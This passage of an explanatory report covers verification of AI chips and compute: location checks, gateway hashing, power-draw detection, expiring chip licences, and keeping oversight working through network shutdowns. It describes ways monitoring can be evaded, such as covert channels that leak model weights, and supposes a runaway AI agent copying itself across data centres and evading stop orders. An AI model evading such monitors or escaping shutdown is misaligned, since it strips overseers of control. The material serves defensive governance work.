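| Extra landmark servers | None if the site's own line is down | Closer limits, and cover for failed landmarks | Can share a cloud provider or login service |
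| Grace period | Gives the site time to reconnect | Removes most false alarms | Gives a smuggler the same time |
| Live video tour | None | Cheaper than a visit | AI can fake the picture |
| Random return of chips | Works if the request reaches the owner | Puts the real chip in an official's hands | Needs trained staff and secure storage |
| On-site audit | Works fully | Can test every chip | Slow, expensive and open to staging |

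Adding landmarks is the cheapest improvement, but it solves only part of the problem. If three landmarks can each time a chip's replies and each is down 1% of the time, all three are down together one millionth of the time, provided they fail independently. Extra landmarks don't help if a cable is cut at the data centre, because none of them can then reach its chips.

A satellite link can keep a site in contact but may be useless for measuring distance. A signal sent through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes at least 480 milliseconds for the round trip. Even at fibre speed, the formula then gives a limit of 48,000 kilometres, and no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. The reply proves that something holding the chip's key is still working, but not where it is. Satellites in low orbit add much less delay and could give a rough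 location.

The seven-day limit suggested earlier for compute verification is a reasonable grace period for a rule about location. A smuggler can fly chips to another country within a week, but the chips will still be missing when the week ends. An owner might go silent for six days, answer on the seventh and then go silent again. The verifier can prevent this by also limiting total silence, for example to 14 days a year, and inspecting any site that exceeds that total. The grace period should be shorter for a rule about how chips are used, because a week may be enough to do the forbidden work.

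Random returns need no data connection at all. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, an official picks a serial number and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If 1,000 chips out of a million are missing, 3,000 random requests have a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

$$1 - 0.999^{3{,}000} \approx 0.95.$$

This may be less disruptive than it sounds. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, the owners of a million chips would already be removing 4,500 a year. A single missing chip would also give investigators a reason to inspect everything its owner has bought.

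On-site audits give the best evidence, but an owner can fake what inspectors see. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the group put serial-number stickers on non-working replicas to fool inspectors, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works and to look for tampered labels. Audits are only one option in the bill. Rehman objects that the bill describes them just as "periodic", since an owner who knows the date can move equipment beforehand. Unannounced visits would be better.

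Some data centres have no internet connection by design, often because they handle secret work. For these "air-gapped" sites, the Act allows audits or certification instead, although trade groups have cited such sites as a reason the Act can't work. Certification is cheap but relies on the owner's word, so it suits owners the verifier already trusts.

An inspector could still use the chips' keys to audit such a site by bringing a small landmark server, connecting it to the internal network and asking each chip to sign a fresh random number. Replicas with copied stickers would fail this test. A short time limit on the replies would catch distant chips answering over a hidden cable, but not chips in a building next door, so the inspector should also trace the cables that leave the site.

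If time is short, the inspector can check a sample of the chips. At a site that should hold 10,000 chips but is missing 100, checking 300 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The inspector has to choose the 300 from the export records, because a sample taken from the racks can't include a missing chip.

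## Check what AI chips compute from evidence stored on site

A chip can be where its owner says it is and still be training a forbidden model. To check for this, the verifier can have evidence of the chips' work recorded at the data centre as it happens, in a form the prover can't change afterwards, and examine it later. Continuous reports from the prover's machines would stop whenever the connection failed, and the prover would control most of the equipment sending them.

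Nuclear inspectors already read the logs of measuring devices at the facility while the owner's staff watch, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for power meters in AI data centres. Keeping the devices off the internet protects the prover too, because the verifier can't easily copy secrets through them or send a sabotage command to many of them at once.

### Six layers of verification

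Baker and colleagues call their six sources of evidence "layers" because a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself, and the others would detect violations it missed. Most of the layers can keep working during a long network failure.

| Layer | How it works | Needs a continuous outside connection? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip signs a record of the model, data and code it used | No, unless the chip needs regular permission to keep running | Researchers have often broken similar features |
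| Network taps | Separate devices log data passing between chips or servers | No | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers re-run some of the declared work | No | The estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblowers | Staff regularly visit an office that the verifier controls | No, if staff can travel | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
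| Interviews | The verifier questions staff in person | No | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Some methods do | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Offline licensing is the exception among the chip features. It makes a chip slow down or stop unless the chip periodically receives confirmation that its owner is complying. If a licence lasts a week, a three-week network outage would shut down an honest data centre. Baker and colleagues describe a version that avoids this, in which a few of the prover's own chips issue the licences. The verifier monitors all communication with those chips, which lets it see each licence but not refuse one.

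Records made by the chips themselves would be the most precise evidence, but the technology is far from ready. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a scheme in which inspectors analyse logs from sampled chips still requires research and development. Taps between servers don't rely on the chip, but they collect far too much data to keep. Baker and colleagues say one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less.

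### The Secure Gateway Device, step by step

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a recorder, called a Secure Gateway Device, at the edge of a data centre, because much less data crosses that edge than moves between the chips inside. The device is meant to make it infeasible to get a hidden job's results out through the data centre's cables without leaving evidence, though it can't stop the job from running.

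1. **Capture the traffic.** The device sits on every link between the chips and the outside world, usually just inside the point where the data centre removes the encryption used on the internet.
2. **Clean the headers.** Data travel in packets, each with a header that contains addresses and control numbers. Senders can choose some of these numbers freely, so they could hide a message in them. The device overwrites them with random values and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between packets can't carry a message either.
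3. **Hash the contents.** The device computes a short fingerprint of each packet's contents, or of a group of packets.
4. **Pass on only the hashes.** These go to the verifier over a separate optical fibre. The prover keeps the original data.
5. **Demand some originals later.** The verifier picks a hash, and the prover sends the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there repeat the work, rebuild the packets and check that they produce the same hash, without showing the data to the verifier.

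Suppose the device hashes packets in groups of 150, and each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word). If a model gives one answer of 120 tokens and then another of 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The facility has to re-run both prompts to check that hash. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more computation to repeat for each check.

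Hashing data in groups also protects users' privacy. A language model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so a verifier who received a hash of a single token in a standard template could hash every possibility and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

### Passive splitters and shared random numbers

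A device like this would normally need a processor that both sides trust. Rival states would struggle to agree on one, because a chip's manufacturer can hide a flaw in it that inspectors may miss and nobody can patch.

Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem with passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre between two outputs and run no software. The verifier's processor computes the hashes, and a splitter on its output gives the prover a copy of everything it sends. The prover can compute the same hashes to confirm that nothing else is leaving. The prover's equipment then adjusts the timing of the hashes, in case the verifier's processor is signalling through tiny delays. Another splitter lets the verifier's processor check that the prover has not changed the hashes.

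The random values used to clean the headers need similar care, since whoever chose them could hide a message in them. Each side's device therefore picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. Both devices reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ, so neither side can steer the result. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk so that packets don't have to wait for them.

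### How many records to check

The verifier can check a random sample of records, as it can with chips. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false, $k$ checks find at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks give

$$1-0.999^{3{,}200} \approx 0.96.$$

The total number of records doesn't affect this result, so a data centre with ten times as much traffic needs no more checks. But the result depends heavily on the rate of cheating. If only one record in 10,000 is false, the same 3,200 checks have a 27% chance of finding one. The formula also assumes that the facility recognises every false record it examines. If it recognises only half, the original 96% chance falls to about 80%.

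Random checks are therefore good at catching widespread cheating but would probably miss a single theft. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips could send out up to 1,260 petabytes a year. A stolen model of one terabyte would be less than a millionth of that, and 3,200 checks would have about a 0.25% chance of finding any of it. Even if the real traffic were 100 times smaller, the chance would be only about 22%. A secure machine at the site could reduce this risk by running a test that takes little compute on every record, such as checking whether it looks like an ordinary answer, and re-running the computation only for the random sample. Baker and colleagues recommend something similar for catching a prover who splices together records from different training runs.

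A careful thief would hide the data inside genuine answers. Chips can round numbers slightly differently each time they run a model, so the facility has to tolerate small differences in the answers, and the prover can encode a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits could escape with each token. A cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity would then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest remaining leak. Making models give exactly the same output every time would fix it, and some recent software can do this with little apparent loss of speed.

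### What happens when the network fails

Cankaya and colleagues did not test their design against a long network failure, but it should be able to work through one because the hashes don't have to leave the site immediately. If the verifier's fibre ends at a sealed store in the data centre, the hashes still reach the store when a cable outside is cut, and an inspector can collect them later.

The store could be small. In the paper's worst case, the device hashes 200 million packets a second, and each hash takes up 32 bytes. Over the 24 days of a level 3 failure, that comes to

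$$200{,}000{,}000 \times 32 \times 86{,}400 \times 24 \approx 13.3 \text{ petabytes},$$

which would fill about 475 drives of 28 terabytes each. Hashing packets in groups of 100 reduces this to 133 terabytes, or five drives.

Hashes delivered late are as trustworthy as prompt ones only if the prover could not access them in the meantime. A prover who controlled the store could replace a record and its hash together. The store therefore needs the verifier's seals, and each hash should be linked to the one before it, as in a tamper-evident log, so that a missing section is obvious.

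Lost hashes are a much bigger problem, because someone can send a one-terabyte model out over a single 100-gigabit link in 80 seconds. The seven-day limit suggested earlier for compute verification is reasonable for evidence that arrives late, but far too long for a period when traffic went unrecorded.

Either side could exploit such a gap. The prover could disable the recorder, blame a cyberattack and send out whatever it liked. The verifier could sabotage its own hash processor, then accuse the prover of cheating or demand a more intrusive inspection. Each side should keep a copy of the hashes. The prover already receives one through the splitter, but that copy is weak evidence because the prover could have altered it. If the verifier's processor signed each batch, the prover could show that its copy was genuine. Each batch should have only one valid signature, or the processor could hide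 information in its choice of signature. A neutral body could hold a third copy.

The two sides also need to agree beforehand on how to judge a gap. The responses below are suggestions.

| What happened | What the verifier can't yet know | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes arrive late, with the seals intact | Nothing extra | Check them as usual |
| Hashes are missing, and the outside link was down too | Whether the chips did hidden work and kept the results for later | Compare power records with declared work, and check more of the first traffic after reconnection |
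| Hashes are missing, but traffic was flowing | What left the site | Investigate the site, and consider a pause if it happens again |
| Hashes are safe, but the prover has lost the originals | Whether those records were honest | Accept a small agreed number and count the rest as failed checks |

An outage that cuts off the data centre's customers also leaves chips idle. Over three weeks, 10,000 idle chips could run a hidden job for about five million chip-hours. The gateway would record nothing because no data would leave the building, so the verifier also needs evidence from inside.

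An attack could also destroy the originals. If ransomware wiped 1% of them, the prover would fail about 32 of 3,200 checks without having cheated. A second copy would prevent this, but it would give thieves another place to find users' conversations. To protect this kind of data, Baker and colleagues suggest either keeping it for a short time, perhaps days, or letting the verifier choose a random sample of hashes and storing only the data behind those. Both could fail in a long outage, because the prover might delete the originals before the verifier could choose. The agreement should suspend deletion until contact resumes.

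Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to unclear findings. The verifier can ask for an explanation, investigate one site more closely, use more intrusive methods, or demand that the prover turn off some or all of its chips. Partial penalties can discourage a prover from committing many small, ambiguous violations. Arms-control experts have found standing commissions useful for discussing such problems between the two sides, and a commission could meet in person if the network were down.

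Faked equipment failures are less of a worry. A prover could encode a message by choosing where to cut off an answer and blaming a broken chip. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 chips, which could conceal roughly one kilobit of data. Even if a network crisis multiplied the number of interruptions by 1,000, sending a one-terabyte model this way would take more than 17,000 years. A short signal, such as whether a hidden experiment had worked, could still get out.

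### What the design assumes and what it would cost

The scheme works only if the gateway is the only way for data to leave the data centre. A hidden radio transmitter, signals sent along the power lines or changes in heat could bypass it. Cankaya and colleagues leave this to physical monitoring of the building, which they don't design. They also don't limit secret messages coming in, because users can type anything. Their traffic estimates are for a language model serving outside customers, so a site that mainly trains models would need its own estimates.

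For 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the verifier would have to store an estimated 200 petabytes of hashes a year. The prover's 1,260 petabytes of originals would need about 45,000 drives, costing €22.5 million at early 2026 prices. That is under 1% of the data centre's cost, but it excludes servers, spare copies and the secure facility. The storage volumes are deliberately high estimates because they assume a separate packet and hash for every token. More efficient storage could reduce them by several orders of magnitude.

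The researchers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with parts costing less than the team's time. So far they have only a design and a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for the cluster in their estimate. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because other researchers have built packet-cleaning devices that run at 100 gigabits a second, and stock exchanges use fast network taps to record trades. It may be harder to secure the building, repeat the model's work exactly and find out whether experts can defeat the system.

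*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also lists committing to data as they cross the network among seven open problems. The article is mainly about zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation followed a stated procedure without revealing private data. A courier could carry such a proof out of an isolated site, and checking it takes seconds at most. But producing a proof for a single pass of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes nearly 15 minutes. A proof that one job ran correctly also doesn't show that the chips did nothing else.

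### Account for the power used

A verifier can look for hidden work by checking whether the declared jobs add up to nearly all the time the chips were active. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as showing that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. Power meters, which need no network connection, can show when the chips were active.

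Power is a poor measure of how much computing a chip has done, though. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy NVIDIA's A100 chip uses per operation. Even with a single number format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on which numbers the chip was multiplying. A prover could run its declared work at the low end of such a range, let the verifier assume it used more energy, and use the difference to run a hidden job.

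In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of the machine's capacity. The hidden job uses a simpler number format that runs twice as fast, so the remaining 58% of the time is enough for

$$0.58 \times 2 = 1.16$$

times the work the machine could do in the declared format. The power reading then rules out nothing that the prover had time to run. This is an upper limit, but the researchers also built a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of capacity. If the verifier can re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the upper limit falls to 0.059. For 10,000 chips, that is still as much computing as 590 of them could do. They measured individual chips with the chips' own energy counters, so a real data centre could give different results.

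Power meters are more useful for recognising training than for measuring how much computing took place. During a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) that a meter taking two readings a second can detect this pattern. Their method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

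The best disguise they found was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93–267% more computing to get an equally good model. However, all the power data were simulated, and the monitoring would also flag other work with a similar rhythm. The method suits an unreliable network well because 24 days of data, at four bytes a reading, would take up less than 20 megabytes, which staff could send over a satellite link.

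*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a more precise approach, using a current sensor clamped to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip. Software learned the electrical pattern of permitted work and flagged anything different. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used only one chip and a very small model, and the operator did not tailor its methods of hiding training to the detector.

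The weak point is the recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out something legitimate, such as the chip sitting idle, the alarm goes off almost constantly and the verifier notices. But an operator who secretly trains a model during the recording can make the detector miss later training without setting off any alarms. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the data used to set the alarm threshold hid a later training run completely. The detector still flagged openly run training, so a simple test of the alarm would have missed the problem. Inspectors should therefore control what the chip runs during the recording.

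These sensors also produce about 35 gigabytes of data a day per chip, much more than a site meter does. A data centre with thousands of chips would have to analyse the data on site and keep only the alarms and a sample of the readings.

### Send inspectors

Physical inspection needs little technology and could start at once. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras, collect the stored hashes and meter readings, and check that nobody has added a cable that bypasses the gateway or a power line that bypasses the meter. Interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work also need little preparation, and Baker and colleagues consider them the most readily available of the six layers. Scher and Thiergart expect most verification technology to take years to develop, but point out that greater site access can often make up for missing technology.

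An inspector sees a site only during a visit, and a prover can stop a forbidden job before the inspector gets inside. Sealed meters can cover the time between visits, and inspectors can check the meters for tampering when they visit. Until someone builds and tests a gateway, meters and visits, backed by interviews and whistleblowers, are probably the best available check on a large training run.

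Scher and Thiergart also favour a physical limit that works even when nobody is monitoring it. The data centre would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips normally exchange when training a model together. This would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment. A group could still train a small model by itself, and new methods may let distant chips train together while exchanging less data. Inspectors would therefore have to review the limit regularly as well as check that it was still in place.

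## Keep oversight working when networks are cut off or split

Sealed meters and visiting inspectors can still monitor a data centre that has lost its connection, but the other oversight channels need a route to the outside, even when someone has deliberately cut the usual one.

The simplest case is an operator that isolates its own systems after a breach, as the European Commission did in October 2026. Overseers can prepare for this with a contract that requires automatic security tools to leave two lines connected, one for logs and one for stop orders, until a named person has considered the effect on oversight. If those lines may also be compromised, the operator has to cut them, and each system then follows its assigned rule to stop or keep running.

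A state may also restrict its whole national network. Sudan did this ten times between April 13 and 23, 2026, for about three and a half hours each time, to prevent cheating in exams, according to *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026). *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026) reports that the number of shutdowns worldwide in 2025 broke the previous year's record, and *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) finds that shutdowns with no end date are increasing each year.

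Authorities might also disconnect networks to contain a fast-moving attack or a runaway AI. There is no well-documented case of a government doing this to stop an AI system, so plans for it rest on analysis and exercises.

### Iran's 88 days offline

Iran's second national shutdown of 2026 is probably the best-measured long example. It began on February 28, after US and Israeli attacks on the country, and lasted 88 days. Traffic from Iran fell to well under 1% of its earlier level, according to Cloudflare (2026). (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, count 86 days because they date the start from March 1.)

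Services inside Iran had minimal disruption at first, according to Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026). Approved users with "white SIM cards" had privileged access to foreign websites. But Filterwatch's *Is Iran Bracing for a Repeat of January?* (2026) reports that disruption spread to those cards, government platforms and the banking system from March 13.

An earlier shutdown, which began on January 8, was shorter but harsher. The authorities also cut the domestic network, mobile phones and landlines, according to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026). Text messages returned after about a week, followed by domestic platforms and then some foreign services. During the shutdown, volunteers used satellite terminals to connect thousands of people and ran a messaging app over parts of the domestic network that still worked.

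Suppose an AI company had a data centre in Iran and a monitoring team abroad. In early January, staff at the site might have had to report to an office in Tehran in person, but in March they could probably have done so remotely. An exemption from the shutdown would have helped for about two weeks. The break lasted 88 days, more than three times the 24 days assumed for level 3. The site could easily have stored its logs for that period, about 4.4 terabytes, but nobody abroad could have read or acted on them.

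Some of the usual signs of an outage were missing. Many monitoring services look for outages by watching the routes that networks advertise to their addresses, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that 80–88% of Iran's address blocks stayed advertised while equipment inside the country discarded the traffic. After both shutdowns, internet scans appeared to find about 3.6 times as many Iranian machines as before, but most of the replies were false and were generated at the country's international gateway. An overseer should therefore test a link by sending the site a signed message and waiting for a signed reply.

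A day after reconnection, traffic had returned to only about 40% of its earlier level, and it later settled at roughly 59%, according to Ohlsen. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) reports that many users could not sign in to Google because its text-message codes no longer arrived. Overseers who depend on such codes could be locked out of their controls even with a working connection, so they need a physical security key or printed codes.

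Iranian officials justified the shutdown partly as protection against cyberattacks. Filterwatch questions this because the communications minister said that about 500 communications sites were attacked during the conflict. His figure is weak evidence either way, because it may include physical strikes and nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded with the network open.

### Disconnecting the internet to stop a rogue AI

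*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and quickly about an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened human survival. It considers three options: nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown, and other AI tools used to fight the rogue system.

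The explosions would produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Even then, data centre buildings might protect the machines inside while power grids failed. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

An internet shutdown could work in several ways, and Vermeer finds serious problems with each:

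- **Withdraw the routes.** The companies that run the internet's backbone could stop advertising how to reach the addresses they serve. The US government would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Turn off the name system.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Most name lookups would probably fail after a day. But a capable AI could use numerical addresses, which don't need the name system.
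- **Disconnect the hardware.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could find other routes.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine it had reached and coordinate that work without the internet.

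The AI tools would either compete with the rogue system for computing power or find and delete it. Vermeer considers them more promising but highly speculative, since a tool strong enough to win might also escape control. He concludes that no existing option is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on planning together in advance. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports that many participants in a RAND exercise similarly thought current capabilities were insufficient to respond to such an attack and wanted a detailed response plan before a crisis. Vermeer co-wrote that report, so the two sources are not fully independent.

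These findings apply to an extreme case. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as dividing a network or cutting power to a data centre, but says they are probably critical parts of an overall strategy. Disconnecting one building is far easier than disconnecting the world, and most incidents would presumably start in one or a few buildings.

### Keep control of a system after cutting it off

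Disconnection can hinder the overseers more than the AI. Suppose a runaway agent has copies in ten data centres, and the authorities cut all ten off from the outside. The copies can no longer spread or coordinate over those connections, but each one keeps running. Warnings stop reaching the monitoring team, and orders to suspend the agent stop reaching the data centres. If the agent controls machinery inside one of the buildings, it may keep doing harm there unobserved.

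Blocking domain names is especially one-sided because it hinders people more than software, which often doesn't need names to connect. Overseers should keep a printed list of the numerical addresses of their most important systems and check beforehand that those systems accept connections by address.

If a stop order takes a minute to arrive and the agent can't interfere with it, staff should send the order first, confirm that it worked and then disconnect. If the agent might read the order and react, they should disconnect first and rely on people at the site. Either way, someone in each building needs written authority to act, a list of the machines involved, and a fixed time to report by phone or radio. If a site misses its call, the coordinators should assume that the agent is still running there.

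People at the site can stop the machines without a network by cutting the power. Scher and Thiergart describe unplugging a whole data centre from both its main and backup supplies, or unplugging particular servers. An outsider could confirm a full shutdown from the site's power use and perhaps from thermal images, and could use cameras or an inspection to confirm that particular servers were unplugged. Cutting all the power also stops any hospital or payment systems in the same building, so Scher and Thiergart advise against housing them alongside AI chips. Cutting the power erases the machines' working memory too, which may hold the best evidence of what the agent was doing.

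A power switch is useful only if someone at the site is willing to use it. If the data centre's owner is breaking the rules, overseers need a system that stops without the owner's help.

### Permissions that expire

Offline licensing lets a chip or model run only while it holds a recently signed licence. If the connection fails and no new licence arrives, the system stops when its current one expires, even though a stop order could not have reached it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that this is necessary because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a hidden, shielded chip with no internet connection.

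Petrie's design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, inside each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition, and works as follows:

1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authority that issues licences.
2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
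4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100.

An earlier design needs no new hardware. In Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, the chip's firmware checks a small signed file that names the chip and states how many clock cycles it may run. The example file allows $10^{15}$ cycles. At 1.7 gigahertz, that lasts

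$$\frac{10^{15}}{1.7 \times 10^9} \approx 588{,}000 \text{ seconds},$$

or 6.8 days. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, but warned that physical attacks on the chip could defeat it.

Other proposals use the same idea for different purposes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests licences for chips exported to countries with a high risk of theft or smuggling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "pause button" that would let governments or an international body halt large training runs by refusing renewals. It allows renewal through people as well as over a network. None of this is ready for an international agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges that off-switches built into chips still need research and development.

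A developer could license a hosted model in software much sooner. The server would accept work only after checking for a fresh signature, so the license could lapse just as an agent's permission to change live systems can. But an intruder with administrator access could remove the check, so it protects better against lost contact than against someone determined to get around it.

### How long a licence should last

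A short licence punishes honest owners during an outage, and a long one helps violators. Suppose an honest owner has $r$ days left on a licence when an outage of $D$ days begins. If no replacement arrives, the chips stand idle for

$$\max(0,\ D-r)$$

days. A violator who cuts the link just after a renewal can run for the licence's full length. The table shows what happens in a 10-day outage.

| Licence | Honest owner who renews every day | Honest owner who renews only at expiry | Violator who cuts the link |
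|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Stops for 3 to 4 days | Stops for 3 to 10 days | Runs for up to 7 days |
| 30 days | Keeps running | Has a one in three chance of stopping | Runs for up to 30 days |

With 10,000 chips, the violator gets about 1.7 million chip-hours from a 7-day licence and 7.2 million from a 30-day one, which could be enough for a substantial forbidden training run. Even the 30-day licence would not have protected honest owners in Iran, because it would have expired about two months before the outage ended.

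The solution is to deliver licences by another route. Petrie (2025) recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback. A licence then has to outlast only the delivery time, not the whole outage. If a courier's round trip takes three days and the site normally renews every day, a five-day licence leaves at least a day to spare. Keeping the chips running for 88 days would take about 18 trips.

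The files are small enough for a courier to carry on a memory stick. Suppose each of 10,000 chips has 1,000 security blocks, and each block needs a 16-byte random number and returns a 64-byte signature. The courier would take out 160 megabytes of random numbers and bring back at least 640 megabytes. The firmware design needs only one file per chip, or about two megabytes in total if each file is 200 bytes.

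Both designs limit work instead of calendar time, so an honest owner with seven days' allowance left could also make it last through a 10-day outage by running the chips at 70% of normal speed. A power cut is a bigger danger, because in both designs a chip loses its remaining allowance when it turns off. The firmware version lets the owner keep spare licences on the chip. But with security blocks, each restart produces new random numbers, so a site that lost power for a minute during a network outage would presumably stay down until the next courier returned.

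An owner could also cheat by saving up spare licences and using them to keep its chips running after the authority had stopped issuing more. Petrie (2024) suggests requiring each chip, before it gets new licences, to provide a signed statement that it has used its old ones.

A gradual limit may be better than a sudden stop. In one scheme that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes, a chip whose licence has expired falls back to 1% of its normal performance. A more lenient rule could allow full speed for seven days, then 10% until day 30. A violator would get the equivalent of

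$$7 + (23 \times 0.1) = 9.3$$

days at full speed instead of 30, while an honest owner could keep the most urgent services going. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes slowing some kinds of work and not others, which might eventually allow a chip to answer users but not to train a model.

### A stop mechanism is also a target

NVIDIA objects to any remote control of this kind. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and points out that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar use its chips. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read protected messages and turned out to have serious flaws.

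NVIDIA has a commercial interest, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can turn off. Part of its case is about controls that work without the user's knowledge, and a published licensing scheme would not be secret. But the security concern is real, and people who favour hardware controls share it. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* lists collateral damage and a single point of failure as drawbacks of shutting down whole chips.

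If chips need licences that expire, an attacker can target the authority that signs them. Petrie (2025) considers two attacks on the authority's keys. An attacker who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, so the scheme would no longer restrict anyone, and one who destroyed every copy could permanently disable all the chips. An attacker could also keep the authority offline. If owners renew daily and licences last seven days, the first chips would stop working after about six days, so a long attack on one office could shut down data centres worldwide.

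Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign together. Joint signing also spreads political power. If three of five governments must sign, a thief needs three keys, but any three governments can also stop the chips by refusing to sign. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states will reject a system that gives one party this power, and reports that nobody has yet designed a shared version in detail.

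A flaw in the signature algorithm would be harder to fix. Petrie's main design wires the public key into the chip and uses elliptic-curve signatures. If the recent suspicions about elliptic curves are right, an attacker could forge licences, and no update could change the wiring. To guard against this kind of problem, Petrie advises mixing blocks that use different algorithms, including some that use no cryptography.

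For chips in ordinary commercial use, the mechanism's risks probably outweigh its benefits until outside experts have tried to break a working version. The case for it is stronger under an international agreement, because the owner of the chips might cut the link and refuse entry to inspectors, and few other mechanisms could then stop the chips without force.

### Choose backup links that fail separately

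No single backup link suits every oversight channel. The capacities and delays below are rough, typical values.

| Link | Capacity | Delay | What can disable it | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private line | 1 to 100 gigabits a second | Milliseconds | A cut to a shared cable route, bad maintenance, or a government order to the carrier | Full monitoring and telemetry |
| Low-orbit satellite | About 100 megabits a second | Under a tenth of a second | Jamming, or a decision by the satellite company | Warnings, summaries of chip readings, stop orders and licences |
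| Shortwave radio | A few kilobits a second | Seconds | Jamming, solar storms or a lack of trained operators | Stop orders and first incident reports |
| Courier | Terabytes per trip | Hours to days | Closed roads or borders | Model files, stored logs and compute verification records |

Sending a day's logs of 50 gigabytes would take about 67 minutes over the satellite link, but more than five years over a shortwave link at 2,400 bits a second. The shortwave link could still send a 500-character incident report in under two seconds. Overseers should decide in advance which few messages go by radio.

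Private lines are the best substitute for the internet while they work, but they can also fail or be disconnected. The NSA network that failed in November was private, although the agency says that its infrastructure has several layers of redundancy and that its critical functions kept working (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). In a national shutdown, the carrier may also have to disconnect private customers.

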